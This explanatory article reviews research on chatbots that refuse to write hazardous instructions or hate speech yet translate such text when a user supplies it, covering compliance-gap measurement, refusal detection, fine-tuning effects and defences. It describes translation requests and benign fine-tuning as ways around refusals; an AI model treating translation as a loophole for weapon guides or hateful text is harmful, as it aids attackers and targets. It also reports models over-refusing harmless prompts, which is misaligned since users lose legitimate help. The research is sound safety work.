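# Language models asked to translate hazardous instructions and harmful text

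## What it means for a language model to translate harmful text

Developers train large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, to decline requests for dangerous material, but whether a model declines can depend on who supplies the material. Suppose a user asks a chatbot for a guide to building a bomb, and it declines. The user then finds such a guide on a German website, pastes it into the conversation and asks for an English translation. Many models will translate it, producing the kind of guide they would have declined to write. *Understanding LLM Behavior When Encountering User-Supplied Harmful Content in Harmless Tasks* (Chu, Qu and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the problem with a request to translate detailed instructions for a nuclear bomb.

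The user's opening question is a direct request because it asks the model itself to produce harmful content and supplies no source text. The German guide is user-supplied text, meaning text that the user gives the model to work on. A refusal is a reply that declines the task. A garbled translation is not a refusal, though some ways of measuring refusals do not distinguish between the two.

### Where refusals come from

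Language models learn to refuse harmful requests during a stage called safety training. For example, Krasnodębska, Kusa and Lipani (2026), in *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models*, collected more than 4,000 harmful questions for each of 12 European languages and paired every question with a refusal and a harmful answer. A training method called direct preference optimization then adjusts the model's weights to make the refusal more probable relative to the harmful answer. After training on enough pairs, the model also refuses harmful questions that were not in the set.

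In pairs like these, the harm is in the question. The instruction "Translate this into French" is harmless and could just as well come before a soup recipe. Chu and colleagues call a task harmful if its intent breaks a developer's usage policy whatever text comes with it, and harmless if the instruction alone looks acceptable. By that test, translation is always a harmless task, so a translation request may not contain anything that a model would react to if it has learned to react to harmful instructions.

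Language models may translate harmful text partly because their safety training data include few translation examples. Chu and colleagues read 500 examples from hh-rlhf, a large public collection of preference data from Anthropic, and found none that resembled a translation case. This is suggestive but not conclusive. Even if the sample was random, up to about 0.6 percent of the collection could still be translation cases, which could amount to hundreds of examples, and developers do not train current models on this dataset alone. Safety training has also carried over to translation in some cases. In 2023, Fu, Li and colleagues reported in *Safety Alignment in NLP Tasks* that models often refused to translate harmful documents that they would readily summarize.

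Translating harmful text is easily confused with a better-known weakness, in which models are more likely to answer harmful requests written in some languages other than English. Krasnodębska and colleagues put 1,400 harmful requests per language to Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta. It gave harmful answers to 0.60 percent of them in English and 34.55 percent in Latvian, which they class as a low-resource language, one with little text available for training models. *AfriGuard* (2026), a study of African languages, found that models refused more of the unsafe requests once the researchers had translated them into English. These are still direct requests for what the model knows, and the choice of language only affects whether the model withholds it.

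Content moderation is another separate case. A platform may translate Amharic posts automatically so that an English-speaking moderator can decide which to remove. The text may be vile, but the platform requested the translation for a moderator whose job is to keep such text from spreading, whereas the bomb guide has no such reader.

### What the text does, and who wants it

Some harmful texts are hazardous instructions, which tell a reader how to make a weapon, prepare a poison or injure themselves. They are dangerous because they are accurate, so a translation that gets a quantity wrong or drops a step may be useless. Chu and colleagues use the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term "information hazard" for the risk that spreading true information will cause harm or help someone to cause it. Harmful expression (hate, threats, propaganda) does harm through its effect on the people who read it.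 It need not be true, and a threat is still threatening when it is translated clumsily.

Averages can hide this difference. The 1,357 harmful texts that Chu and colleagues used fall into ten categories taken from OpenAI's moderation classifier, a separate model that labels text as harmful or harmless by category. Instructions for self-harm account for 225 of the texts, and four categories of hate and harassment account for 356. The rest are sexual or violent, or concern self-harm in other ways. No category is specifically for weapons or poisons, so readers can learn rather little from an overall average about how models handle bomb guides, the usual example of a dangerous text.

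The requester matters as much as the text. A translation gives a requester who cannot read the source access to it. How much this helps depends on what else the requester could have used, most obviously Google Translate or another dedicated translation engine. The requester's counterfactual gain is what the chatbot provides beyond the best alternative.

Another user can already read the source, and may have written it, but wants to reach people who speak another language. This user learns nothing from the translation. Chu and colleagues describe such a case, in which a model takes an English text on ways to bully people and translates it into French, and any harm falls on French speakers who never used the chatbot. The quality of the prose may matter more here than access to the content, because the text has to persuade or frighten its readers.

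The kind of text, whether instructions or propaganda, does not reliably indicate whether the user can read the original. A manual's author may want it in five languages. Someone who receives a threatening letter in a language they do not know needs an exact translation, slurs included, and a model that refuses or softens the text leaves them worse off. The wording of the request can be identical in all these cases.

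### The compliance gap

The translation compliance rate is the share of harmful user-supplied texts that a model translates instead of refusing. To see how far the model treats translation as a special case, compare that rate with its behavior when a user asks for the same content directly:

*compliance gap = T − D*

*T* is the translation compliance rate, and *D* is the share of direct requests for the same content that the model fulfils. A gap of zero between them means that the model fulfils both kinds of request equally often. A negative gap means that it refuses translation requests more often than direct requests.

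Here is an invented model, which faces 200 harmful texts and 200 direct requests that ask for the same things.

| Content | Translated (*T*) | Direct requests fulfilled (*D*) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 hazardous instructions | 40 (40%) | 4 (4%) | 36 points |
| 100 pieces of harmful expression | 90 (90%) | 14 (14%) | 76 points |
| All 200 | 130 (65%) | 18 (9%) | 56 points |

The overall gap is 65 − 9 = 56 percentage points. If an experimenter instead tests translation on the harmful expression and direct requests on the instructions, the apparent gap is 90 − 4 = 86 points. Swapping the two sets gives 40 − 14 = 26 points. The model is the same in each case, and the apparent gap changes because insults and bomb guides are refused at different rates. Measuring the true gap therefore requires the same content in both conditions, and subtracting one paper's refusal rate from another's is a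 poor substitute.

Comparing translation requests with direct requests also requires matching their languages. Each translation rate applies to a source and target language in that order, so a rate for German to English may not hold for English to German. If the direct requests are in English but the translations are into Latvian, the result also reflects any weakness the model has in Latvian.

Matched material is not hard to make. Chu and colleagues had an uncensored model write harmful questions and answer them, then gave the answers to other models to process. An experimenter could use each question from such a collection as the direct request and its answer as the text to translate.

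Even then, a text for translation arrives complete, whereas a direct request leaves the model to find the content, and the model may comply but produce something useless. Quan, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *A Blind Spot in Alignment*, asked 32 models to design toxic proteins. Ten of the models refused nothing, yet the share of each model's replies that passed computer screening as plausible toxins ranged from zero to 24.4 percent across those ten. A weak model that fulfils every direct request may provide little useful information, but it needs only to know the languages to translate a competent manual.

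### Detecting a refusal

Calculating both rates requires deciding which of thousands of replies are refusals. The simplest method searches for set phrases such as "I'm sorry" or "I cannot". It misses refusals worded differently and flags replies that merely sound apologetic. *sudoLLM* (2025) gives the example of a medical answer that begins by being sorry to hear about the patient's discomfort and goes on to help. In translation tasks, a refusal may also be written in the target language, where a search for English phrases will miss it, and a faithful translation may contain "I cannot" because the source does.

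Quan and colleagues checked three automatic methods against human labels on 200 replies to their protein requests. People labeled 94 of the replies as refusals and 106 as compliant. The last column below is calculated from the other two.

| Method | Refusals found, of 94 | Compliant replies wrongly flagged, of 106 | Compliance rate it would report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human consensus | 94 | 0 | 53% |
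| List of 31 set phrases | 53 | 4 | 71.5% |
| GPT-4o as judge | 84 | 2 | 57% |
| Smaller model fine-tuned as judge | 87 | 13 | 50% |

So the same 200 replies yield a compliance rate anywhere from 50 to 71.5 percent. (Fine-tuning means further training of a finished model on a smaller set of examples, here replies with human labels.)

Errors in detecting refusals distort the measured compliance gap. Let *r* be the share of refusals that a method finds and *f* the share of compliant replies that it wrongly flags. If both are the same for translations and direct requests, the measured gap equals the true gap multiplied by (*r* − *f*). For the phrase list that factor is about 0.53, which would shrink the invented model's gap from 56 points to 29. With GPT-4o as the judge, the measured gap would be 49 points. These error rates come from protein design and will differ for translation, but a crude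 detector still makes the gap look smaller than it is when its error rates are the same for both conditions. If they differ, the measured gap can be too large or too small.

A language model judge handles varied wording better than a phrase list does. In *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026), the judge's decision on whether a reply complied matched the human label for 95 of 100 replies. Agreement can be lower when prompts mix languages. *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity* (2026) measures agreement on refusals between a judge and one human annotator using Cohen's kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Kappa was 0.95 for English replies, 0.93 for Chinese replies and 0.85 for replies to prompts that switched between the two. Unlike a phrase list, a judge may also refuse to judge because it too has had safety training,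 as *Think Before Refusal* (2025) points out.

A judge typically errs by counting a reply as a refusal when it hedges and then helps. In *The Alignment Veto*, Zahraei, Tur and colleagues (2025) asked models survey questions about social values and used a small model to pick out the refusals. Three people read 500 of the replies it picked and found that 136 (27.2 percent) contained an answer. These replies often began with a disclaimer that the model had no opinion or no data, then gave a number. The errors clustered in a few long-winded models, and errors this uneven can change how models rank. One of these models, FANAR-1.9B, had seemed to refuse sensitive questions 20.5 points more often than harmless ones, but the difference fell to 1.9 points after correction.

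Chu and colleagues describe hedged replies in which the model apologizes, declines to translate the original and offers a more polite version that is still harmful. Matching against a list of refusal phrases would classify these replies as refusals. Counting them as compliance seems more accurate for a bomb guide than for an insult, because polite wording leaves the guide's instructions intact but may remove the insult's content.

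A moderation classifier avoids the question of wording by checking only whether the reply is harmful. Chu and colleagues used OpenAI's for their main results, after finding that its labels matched those of human annotators on about 81 percent of 600 replies. But such a classifier cannot show why a reply is harmless. When they diluted harmful passages with harmless ones, one model, Vicuna, gave harmful replies less often, and they found by manual checking that the drop was mostly due to unstable output. The classifier's labels alone would have suggested that Vicuna was refusing more often. *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* (2026) addresses a related problem by giving its judge an extra label for replies in which a model says it cannot read the language of the request. Studies of translation need a similar label, especially for low-resource languages,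 where a model is most likely to fail without refusing.

Researchers still check other evaluation methods against human annotators, but the annotators also disagree with each other. Quan's two annotators gave the same label to 90.5 percent of replies before discussion. In Chu's experiments, the two annotators sometimes disagreed because one did not know an obscure slur, and other times because they differed on how severe a sexual description was. The work took annotators fluent in English more than 300 person-hours. Annotators who check translations must also read the target language well enough to notice when a model has left out the most harmful sentence.

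## Llama 2 and Gemini in 2023, when translation was the task most often refused

Llama 2, a family of open models that Meta released in July 2023, summarized harmful documents about three times as often as it translated them. Fu and colleagues found this in December 2023, when they gave two of the family's chat models the same documents with seven different instructions and with no instruction. The models complied least often with translation in almost every comparison. Tests in 2026 found the opposite ranking in newer models, so these results are out of date. Fu proposed that an imbalance in the training data made refusal depend on the task. That is still a natural first guess, but the low translation rate is the hardest result to explain this way.

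### Seven instructions for the same document

Fu and colleagues used language models to generate the documents. They started with about 500 requests from AdvBench, a public list of harmful prompts on subjects such as tax fraud and bomb making. Safety-trained models refuse such requests, so the researchers used an automated attack to make Llama 2 7B and Vicuna 7B, two open chatbots with seven billion parameters each, answer them. This produced 8,386 passages, of which 6,985 remained after the researchers removed those that were repetitive or not in English. They put the average length of the remaining passages at 1,520 tokens, or roughly 1,100 words.

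That makes about 14 documents per request, so the full set is much less varied than its size suggests. To check that near-duplicates were not driving the results, the researchers also ran every task on 1,000 documents chosen for diverse topics. Small models wrote all of these texts, and many of the guides may be wrong. This matters little for measuring refusals, because an inaccurate bomb guide looks much like an accurate one.

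Fu and colleagues gave the model each document with one of seven instructions or with none. The wording came from templates written for *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners* (Wei, Bosma and colleagues, 2021), an early paper on training models to follow instructions. The translation task covered only English to Chinese. The question-answering task asked about the document's contents, so it was not a direct request. Fu and colleagues detected refusals by searching the replies for set phrases in English.

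The table gives the percentage of documents that each model processed.

| Instruction | Llama 2 7B, all documents | Llama 2 7B, 1,000 most toxic | Llama 2 13B, all documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summarize in three sentences | 26.0 | 17.4 | 28.5 |
| Name the sentiment | 18.9 | 10.5 | 19.7 |
| Restore capital letters to a lower-case copy | 16.1 | 7.1 | 22.0 |
| Answer a question about the text | 12.8 | 9.4 | 11.3 |
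| Choose a topic from a list | 12.7 | 7.1 | 16.6 |
| No instruction | 11.6 | 7.2 | 11.2 |
| Write the next sentence | 8.7 | 5.1 | 15.7 |
| Translate into Chinese | 7.7 | 2.3 | 10.5 |

Both models were tested on five sets of documents, and in nine of the ten comparisons they complied least often when asked to translate. The exception was Llama 2 13B on the 1,000 least toxic documents. It translated 22.3 percent of those, slightly above its rates for answering questions (20.4 percent) and for documents without an instruction (20.5 percent).

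Llama 2 7B summarized malicious documents more often than it translated them, but it still refused about three quarters of the requests for a summary, even though the paper's abstract describes models that summarize such documents effectively. On the full set, it complied with 7.7% of translation requests. Its compliance rate for translation was therefore at most 7.7 points higher than its rate for direct requests to write the same content, which Fu and colleagues did not measure.

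The toxicity of a document affected translation more than any other task. Llama 2 7B translated 2.3 percent of the most toxic documents and 19 percent of the least toxic, an eightfold difference. It summarized 17.4 percent of the most toxic and 39 percent of the least toxic. Fu and colleagues label these two subsets "most harmful" and "least harmful", but they sorted the documents with a detector of toxic language. That method suits harmful expression better than hazardous instructions, because a politely worded guide to making explosives could score very low.

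### What counted as a refusal

Detecting refusals by matching set phrases produces errors, and here they affected some tasks more than others. The list includes "Hello!", "As an" and "I do not", so a perfectly recapitalized scam email that opens with "Hello!" counts as a refusal. A good Chinese translation of the same email counts as compliance, but so does a refusal written in Chinese. Both errors raise the compliance rate for translation relative to the other tasks, so they cannot explain why translation had the lowest rate.

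The phrase list also counts a reply as a refusal when a model declines because its Chinese is poor, which lowers the measured compliance rate for a reason unrelated to harm. Llama 2's Chinese was poor. *Llama 2* (2023), Meta's paper on the models, reports that 89.7 percent of the text they were first trained on was English and 0.13 percent was Chinese, and it warns that the models may not be suitable for use in other languages. Fu and colleagues print samples of Llama 2 7B's Chinese in which whole English phrases are left untranslated and some Russian appears mid-sentence. One sample translates "Week 1" and "Week 2" as "every Monday" and "every Tuesday". The phrase list counts garbled translations like these as compliance.

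The December 2023 version of the paper gives no rates for harmless documents, so it doesn't show how often Llama 2 declined text simply because it was in Chinese. Still, poor Chinese is unlikely to be the main reason for the low translation rate, because it should hamper toxic and mild documents about equally, and the model translated eight times as many of the mild ones. The refusals that Fu and colleagues print also give moral reasons, for instance that the content is not appropriate to discuss.

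OpenAI's GPT-4, which has much better Chinese, also refused to translate. The researchers tried it on a small number of documents and print cases in which it refused outright. In the version that appeared in August 2024 at ACL, a computational linguistics conference, Fu and colleagues added Google's Gemini to the models they report as refusing some tasks more often than others. They also found that models complied more often after doing other tasks on the same document.

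Three other open models, Vicuna, ChatGLM2 and Falcon, processed harmful documents almost every time, whatever the task. Fu and colleagues concluded that these models had no safety training for work on documents and left them out of the study. The ranking therefore covers only models selected because they refused some requests, and someone who wanted a harmful document translated in 2023 could have used one of the other three.

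### Uneven training data as the cause

Fu and colleagues trace the differences between tasks to two stages of training. In the first, instruction training, a developer shows the model many tasks, each with an instruction and a good answer. Wei and colleagues, for example, turned 62 existing datasets into instructions, with up to 30,000 examples from each. Eleven of the datasets were for summarization and eight for translation. Next comes safety training, which concentrates on questions such as how to make a bomb. The model therefore gets a lot of practice at working with documents and hardly any at refusing to process them. On this account, a model should process harmful text most readily in tasks that are common in instruction training and absent from safety training.

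Fu and colleagues took harmful texts from BeaverTails, a public collection that people had labeled for safety, and compared how often models complied with tasks on the 1,000 longest, the 1,000 shortest and a random 1,000. In most tasks, compliance was highest for the longest texts. This is what one would expect if safety training consists mainly of short prompts, and Meta's data fit that description. *Llama 2* reports an average prompt length of 31.4 tokens across the company's 1.4 million preference comparisons, which cover helpfulness as well as safety. The average document in Fu's experiment was almost 50 times as long.

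Translation does not fit this explanation. Translation and summarization are both common in instruction training, so Llama 2 should have performed both readily, but it refused translation most often and summarization least often. Fu and colleagues also suggest that instruction datasets seldom include restoring capital letters or writing the next sentence. If so, Llama 2 should have refused those two tasks more often than translation, but on the full set both model sizes refused them less often.

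A defender of the account could argue that the language pair matters. The translation datasets that Wei and colleagues used pair English with French, German, Spanish and five other languages, but not with Chinese. Llama 2 may have had plenty of practice at summarizing English but very little at translating it into Chinese, and so a weaker tendency to comply with those translation requests. This is possible but hard to check. Meta began with public instruction data from a later and larger collection than Wei's. It then set aside millions of outside examples and relied on 27,540 written by its own contractors, because the results were better. Even if the argument holds for Llama 2, it narrows the account from translation in general to one language pair, and it does not explain why GPT-4 refused.

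An automatic classifier gave the highest harmfulness scores to summaries, translations and recapitalized copies, which all preserve much of the source. Of these three tasks, only translation had a low compliance rate, although Fu and colleagues initially expected models to refuse the tasks that would reproduce the most harmful content. The most telling comparison is with recapitalizing, which reproduces the entire document word for word in fluent English. Llama 2 did that about twice as often as it translated.

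The words in the documents do not explain the ranking either, because they were the same in all eight conditions. They probably do explain why refusals were so common overall. *Llama 2* reports that the chat models sometimes refused harmless prompts containing words such as "bomb", and gives a request for a "Christmas Crack" recipe as an example of a prompt that only looks dangerous. Fu's documents are full of such words, and Llama 2 7B refused 88 percent of the documents when they came with no instruction.

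The BeaverTails texts show the effect of requesting a translation most clearly. When Llama 2 7B received the 1,000 longest of these texts without an instruction, 32.1 percent of its replies contained no refusal phrase. The figure was 34.4 percent with an instruction to summarize, but only 7.7 percent with an instruction to translate into Chinese. The translation instruction itself therefore seems to have prompted refusals of some kind that the text alone did not.

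Meta's safety training may be the reason. The company asked contractors to write prompts that might provoke unsafe replies, and gave them a list of styles to try. *Llama 2* includes non-English languages on that list, along with misspelling and role play. The model then learned to prefer safe replies to those prompts. If enough of them combined a dangerous subject with a foreign language, Llama 2 could have learned to treat the combination as a warning sign. A request to translate a bomb guide into Chinese has both elements. The training data would still be the cause, but the safety data would cover more than Fu and colleagues assume. Testing this conjecture would require two versions of a model, one trained with such prompts and one without, and Meta released only the finished product.

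### Adding refusals to the training data

If models process harmful documents because their training contains too few refusals of such documents, adding some should help. Fu, Xiao and colleagues (2024) tried this in *Cross-Task Defense*, which appeared in May 2024. They gathered up to 2,000 harmful documents from the earlier study and from BeaverTails, with an average length of about 700 tokens, and combined each with a task instruction and a refusal. Llama 2 7B wrote the refusals, so they responded to the particular document instead of repeating a formula. To keep the models useful, the researchers mixed in 20,000 harmless examples from Alpaca, a public set of instructions and answers. Fine-tuning then adjusted the model to increase this quantity:

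*L = Σ log p(y⁺ | x⁺) + Σ log p(y⁻ | a, x⁻)*

The first sum covers the harmless examples, where *x⁺* is a request and *y⁺* a good answer to it. The second covers the harmful documents *x⁻*, each with a task instruction *a* and a refusal *y⁻*. Increasing *L* makes the good answers and the refusals more probable, but it does not guarantee that the model learns to refuse because of the harm. If the harmless examples rarely include a long document, a model that refuses every long document will also do well on both sums.

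The researchers trained Llama 2 7B and its predecessor Llama 1 7B on refusals for one task at a time, then tested each model on four other tasks with 100 harmful documents. With only ten refusals in the training data, the models processed at least 93 percent of the documents on average, so they started out very different from the chat models in the first study. The table shows the average percentage they processed after training on more refusals.

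| Task in the refusal training | Llama 1, 500 refusals | Llama 1, 2,000 refusals | Llama 2, 500 refusals | Llama 2, 2,000 refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summarization | 57.5 | 22.0 | 38.0 | 46.3 |
| Translation | 36.3 | 34.0 | 54.3 | 64.3 |
| Sentiment | 41.8 | 56.8 | 54.8 | 58.3 |
| Restoring capitals | 49.3 | 41.3 | 59.5 | 65.3 |
| Next sentence | 34.5 | 33.5 | 62.3 | 59.0 |

Refusals carried over from one task to others. After training on 500 examples of refusing to summarize, Llama 2 processed 38 percent of the documents on the four tasks for which it had been given no refusal examples. Safety training can therefore provide some protection on tasks it leaves out, so the number of translation examples in a dataset is a weak guide to what a model will do. This also limits what the original account can explain, since it assumes that safety training has little effect beyond the tasks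 it covers.

Fu and colleagues recommend concentrating on summarization, the most permissive task in their first study, and say that both models did best with it. The table supports this for Llama 2, but for Llama 1 only with 2,000 examples of refusals. With 500, summarization was the worst of the five choices for Llama 1, and translation was the second best. The rows are not strictly comparable, because each average leaves out the task used in training. More refusals did not reliably help, and Llama 2 complied more often after 2,000 examples of refusing to translate than after 500.

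Refusal training reduced Llama 1's usefulness far more than Llama 2's. After training on 500 refusals, Llama 1 rejected about 30 percent of harmless texts from BeaverTails and about 80 percent of ordinary news articles, which is consistent with having learned to refuse long documents in general. Llama 2 largely avoided this. When the researchers divided the 500 refusals among all five tasks, Llama 2 still summarized 87 of 100 harmless BeaverTails texts and 96 of 100 news articles, while Llama 1 summarized only 29 of the articles. Mixing the tasks also helped with restoring capitals, the task on which refusals had been hardest to teach. Llama 2 recapitalized 75 percent of the harmful documents after training on that task alone, but 30 percent after the mixed training.

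## Models in 2024 that refused to write harmful text but translated it

In tests from September 2024, GPT-4o-mini, a small, inexpensive OpenAI model, refused all 50 requests to write harmful text but translated 45 of 49 harmful French texts into English. Jan, AlDahoul and colleagues (2024) reported these results in *Multitask Mayhem*, which also tested Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash and Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. All three models are now obsolete. COLING, a computational linguistics conference, published the work as *Multitask-Bench* in January 2025. Fu and colleagues had compared translation only with other ways of processing a document. Jan and colleagues also asked models to write harmful material from scratch, which comes closer to measuring a compliance gap.

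The table gives the percentage of harmful prompts that each model answered.

| Request | GPT-4o-mini | Gemini 1.5 Flash | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write harmful text | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Write malicious code | 12 | 8 | 39.2 |
| Translate a harmful text | 91.8 | 14.3 | 29.4 |
| Choose an answer to a harmful question | 51.8 | 23.2 | 80.4 |

Jan and colleagues call these figures attack success rates, and so treat every translation as a failure by the model. The prompts in the last row are multiple-choice questions, such as whether men or women are always too sensitive.

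### Different harms in the two tests

The 91.8-point gap between GPT-4o-mini's compliance with translation requests and with writing requests comes from two tests that used different content. The translation prompts came mainly from ToxiGen, a set of machine-generated hateful and biased statements about 13 minority groups, and CrowS-Pairs, a set of paired sentences for detecting social biases. Jan and colleagues based the writing requests on Meta's usage policy, which also covers weapons, drugs, crime and misinformation. Those requests state the harm explicitly, for example by asking for hate speech or for posts that glamorize drug use, while the hostile sentences given for translation are not labeled as harmful.

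Jan and colleagues print two of the translation prompts, both from French to English, with responses from fine-tuned versions of the models. In one, the model translated a tweet that contains a homophobic slur and wishes cancer on its readers. In the other, it refused to translate a string of crude insults aimed at nobody in particular. The French in both prompts reads like a machine translation from English, and the model's English version of the tweet is clumsy.

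Even so, some of GPT-4o-mini's gap is probably real. The model refused every writing request, including those for hate speech, yet translated nearly all the hateful sentences. The gap may be smaller than these results suggest, because some of those sentences may be mild stereotypes that GPT-4o-mini would also have written if asked for an example.

The zeros in the first row also depend on the kind of writing requested. Llama 3.1 8B fulfilled direct requests for malicious code more often than it translated harmful texts. Gemini wrote 4 of 50 malicious programs and translated 7 of 49 texts, a small difference. Only GPT-4o-mini translated harmful texts far more often than it wrote either harmful prose or malicious code. The standard for code was low, though. A script that encrypts a single file with a placeholder key and then decrypts it counted as compliance with a request for ransomware.

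The source collections contain hateful and biased sentences, so the results provide little evidence about hazardous instructions. Models may have been stricter with other material. In *The Heterogeneous Safety Impacts of Benign Multilingual Fine-Tuning*, Hawkins, Rawal and colleagues (2026) used Google Translate to put 440 harmful requests, such as how to build a bomb, into eight more languages because language models refused to translate so many of them. They give no refusal rate and name no models, and a model may refuse to translate a request when it would translate a plain statement.

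### Forty-nine prompts

Jan and colleagues report 49 translation prompts. The percentages for GPT-4o-mini and Gemini are consistent with that total, but Llama's fit a total of 51, and a few of its later results fit 50. The Wilson intervals below give the range of underlying rates reasonably compatible with these small counts, if the prompts are a random sample of similar texts.

| Model | Texts translated | Rate | 95% interval |
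|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 45 of 49 | 91.8% | 81–97% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 15 of 51 | 29.4% | 19–43% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 7 of 49 | 14.3% | 7–27% |

GPT-4o-mini clearly differs from Llama and Gemini, but the intervals for those two overlap, so their order is uncertain. The zeros for writing are also estimates, because a model that refuses 50 out of 50 requests could still have an underlying compliance rate of up to about 7 percent.

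Errors in detecting refusals matter less here than in the 2023 experiments. Jan and colleagues used GPT-4o as the judge, and its labels matched the majority vote of three people on 92 to 97 percent of replies. For GPT-4o-mini's 205 replies across all four tasks, that implies about 16 errors, too few to account for the 45 translations.

### Training on harmless translations

A company that wants a translation tool may fine-tune a general model on examples of good translations. *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023) had already shown that fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken a model's refusals. According to *Do as I do (Safely)* (Eiras, Petrov and colleagues, 2024), Llama 2 7B in that earlier work gave harmful answers to 16.1 percent of harmful instructions after one pass through the Alpaca dataset. The 2024 paper's own test of the model before fine-tuning found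 no harmful answers.

Jan and colleagues tested whether the effect depends on the task by fine-tuning each model on 1,000 harmless examples of a single task and then repeating the harmful prompts. The translation examples were French texts with their English versions, the same language pair as in the printed test prompts. The table gives the translation compliance rate, in percent, before and after training, and includes three more open models.

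| Training examples | GPT-4o-mini | Gemini 1.5 Flash | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 2 7B | Gemma 1.1 7B | Phi-3-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.8 | 14.3 | 29.4 | 18.4 | 24.4 | 61.2 |
| Translation | 91.8 | 8.2 | 98 | 32.6 | 100 | 100 |
| Code | 95.9 | 14.3 | 100 | 100 | 97.9 | 100 |
| Summaries of scientific papers | 93.9 | 6.1 | 43.1 | 36.7 | 67.3 | 100 |
| Sentiment of financial news | 89.8 | 6.1 | 68.6 | 14.3 | 48.9 | 100 |

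After the translation examples, Llama 3.1 8B translated 50 of 51 harmful texts, up from 15. GPT-4o-mini translated 45 of 49 both before and after, and Gemini's count fell from 7 to 4.

Practice at translating is the obvious explanation for Llama's jump. In all 1,000 examples, the French text was followed by a translation, never a refusal, and the harmful prompts had the same format. Llama mostly kept refusing other requests. It still wrote none of the 50 harmful texts, and its rate for malicious code fell from 39.2 to 25.5 percent. Gemma's rise from 24.4 to 100 percent also fits this explanation.

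But Llama 3.1 8B translated every harmful text after training on code, which contains no practice at translating French. Llama 2 7B also translated all 49 texts after training on code, but only 16 after training on translation. A more general cause must therefore also be involved. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) trained a small Llama 3.2 model on ordinary questions, first with answers from a public dataset and then with answers the model had written itself. Training on its own answers weakened its refusals much less, so they attribute most of the damage to how new the material is to the model. That could explain the effect of raw code from GitHub, which looks very unlike a chatbot's usual replies. A French sentence with its English translation is closer to those replies, so practice is the better explanation for what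 the translation examples did to Llama 3.1 and Gemma.

GPT-4o-mini could hardly translate more texts after training, since it had refused only four before. The translation examples raised both closed models' rates on the multiple-choice prompts, from 51.8 to 91.1 percent for GPT-4o-mini and from 23.2 to 42.9 percent for Gemini, but Gemini translated no more harmful text than before.

A filter may have lowered Gemini's rate. According to Google's *safety setting* guide from July 2024, the developer interface blocked content with a medium or high probability of being unsafe unless the developer changed the setting. If Jan and colleagues kept that default, the 14.3 percent is the rate for the model and filter together, and fine-tuning the model would not have weakened the filter. Google's *Safety settings* guide for 2026 says the filter is off by default for Gemini 2.5 and later models.

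The training also differed. Llama made one pass through its examples in batches of two, for a total of 500 updates. The closed models made five passes through theirs in batches of 16, for a little over 300 updates, by methods their developers do not disclose. OpenAI also seems to add its own protections. When Fraser and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini on harmless data in 2025, it fulfilled fewer harmful requests than before, and the log recorded a check against OpenAI's usage policies. Those were direct requests, however, and in 2024 GPT-4o-mini's rate for malicious code rose from 12 to 48 percent after training on code, despite any protections OpenAI had then.

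Gemini's fall of three texts could easily be chance. When Jan and colleagues repeated one of their experiments three times, GPT-4o-mini answered between 30 and 38 of the 205 harmful prompts. Fraser and colleagues trained the same small Llama on the same data with five random seeds, and the share of harmful requests it fulfilled ranged from 73 to 82 percent. Even a fall that wasn't chance would not be strange. When Hawkins and colleagues fine-tuned six small open models on harmless examples in nine languages, compliance with harmful requests rose in some and fell in others. After training on Portuguese, one Gemma 3 model fulfilled four times as many harmful requests in Portuguese. The smallest Qwen3 model became less compliant after training in every language except Chinese. None of this variation is large enough to explain Llama 3.1's rise from 15 texts to 50.

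A developer who checked only direct requests would miss that rise, because Llama 3.1 8B refused all 50 writing requests after the translation training, as it had before. Eiras and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on seven datasets for narrow tasks, such as math problems and multiple-choice questions, and found that it still refused all the harmful instructions in one standard set. They conclude that well-meaning users are unlikely to produce a harmful model by accident when they fine-tune one for a specific task. But a model can pass such a test and still no longer refuse harmful requests that involve the task it was trained on.

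### Safety data and filters

Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues (2023) found in *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs* that adding a few hundred safety examples, about 3 percent of the training data, made a fine-tuned Llama model substantially safer. Jan and colleagues added 200 of these examples to each set of 1,000. They also put a filter on each model: OpenAI's moderation classifier for GPT-4o-mini, Google's strictest setting for Gemini, and Meta's Llama Guard for Llama. The table shows the translation compliance rates, in percent, of the models with translation training.

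| Training and protection | GPT-4o-mini | Gemini 1.5 Flash | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation examples only | 91.8 | 8.2 | 98 |
| With existing safety data | 57.1 | 18.4 | 98 |
| With existing safety data and a filter | 16.3 | 6.1 | 32 |
| With multitask safety data, no filter | 6.1 | 0 | 35 |

The existing safety data made no difference to Llama's translations, but reduced its rate for malicious code from 25.5 to 2 percent, so the model was learning to refuse in other tasks. After training on summaries, the same 200 examples cut Llama's translation rate from 43.1 to 2 percent. Refusals can therefore carry over to translation, as they did from task to task in the experiments of Fu and colleagues, but apparently not when the model is trained on 1,000 examples of translating whatever it is given.

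Some filters worked much better than others. On the models without fine-tuning, OpenAI's classifier cut GPT-4o-mini's rate from 91.8 to 28.6 percent, and Google's strictest setting cut Gemini's from 14.3 to 4.1 percent. Llama Guard caught only 3 of the 15 texts that Llama translated. Jan and colleagues describe OpenAI's classifier as limited to English, which mattered less here because the translations were into English. A request to translate French into Arabic would be a harder test for it.

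Jan and colleagues then built their own safety dataset of 2,020 prompts covering text writing, code, classification and translation. For the translation part, they had uncensored models answer harmful prompts and ran the answers through Google Translate. Adding this dataset at the same 20 percent brought the translation rate to 8.2 percent or less in 11 of the 12 fine-tuned models. The exception was Llama with translation training, which still translated about a third of the harmful texts, down from 98 percent. That was no better than the result from the older safety data combined with a filter.

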